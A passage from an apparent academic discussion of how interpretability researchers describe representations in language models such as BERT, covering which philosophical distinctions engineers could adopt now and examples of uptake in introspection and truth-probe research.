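| Methodological nominalism | Treating the state as standing for the subject's number gives an accurate model of how BERT chooses verbs. | Predictions that hold up when researchers change the input or the activation | Errors depend partly on what researchers want to explain |

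Level 3 and elimination are almost the same, since a causal paraphrase preserves the sense in which a network uses a representation. Engineers could adopt either one now. Reform also requires that a representation can be wrong, and that requirement needs more work from philosophers first.

### What engineers could adopt now

An engineer can name the state, the property, the decoder, the task and the edit without a theory of content. For example, they might write, "At the hidden verb, a weighted sum of the layer-12 activation separates singular from plural subjects, and moving the activation along the direction defined by those weights changes the verb's number." Adding "Level 3" would help readers from other fields, but the sentence is clear without it. The engineer can also call plurality the "proposed content" to show that other contents might fit the same results.

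The structuralist labels don't need a theory of content either, but they are useful only to authors who make claims about reality. Researchers can already make partial use of Chalmers's distinctions. For example, they can test whether a state links "plural" to the right noun before anyone settles what makes the state about that noun. Reform in Favela and Machery's sense has to wait for a theory of content, unless engineers agree on a standard of error, which would then be a standard that observers had chosen.

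The best evidence that anyone has adopted such proposals concerns particular distinctions, not whole vocabularies. Williams and colleagues describe how research on introspection in language models changed. Early studies measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. Philosophers pointed out that a model might get such answers right by inference from what it had learned about similar systems. The philosopher Robert Long proposed ways to control for this in 2023, then worked with interpretability researchers on an experiment that tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. Similarly, after Levinstein and Herrmann criticised early truth probes, Marks and Tegmark built new datasets to address the failures and used interventions to check whether the probed states affected the output.

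In both cases researchers took up a distinction that changed what they had to measure. Examples of researchers changing how they write are harder to find. Baker and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers increasingly use Level 3 tools, but this change in methods could have happened without any proposal about words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strict 2025 definition resembles Harding's three criteria, but other recent papers still call every hidden activation a representation. Williams and colleagues themselves say that only a minority of interpretability research engages with philosophy.
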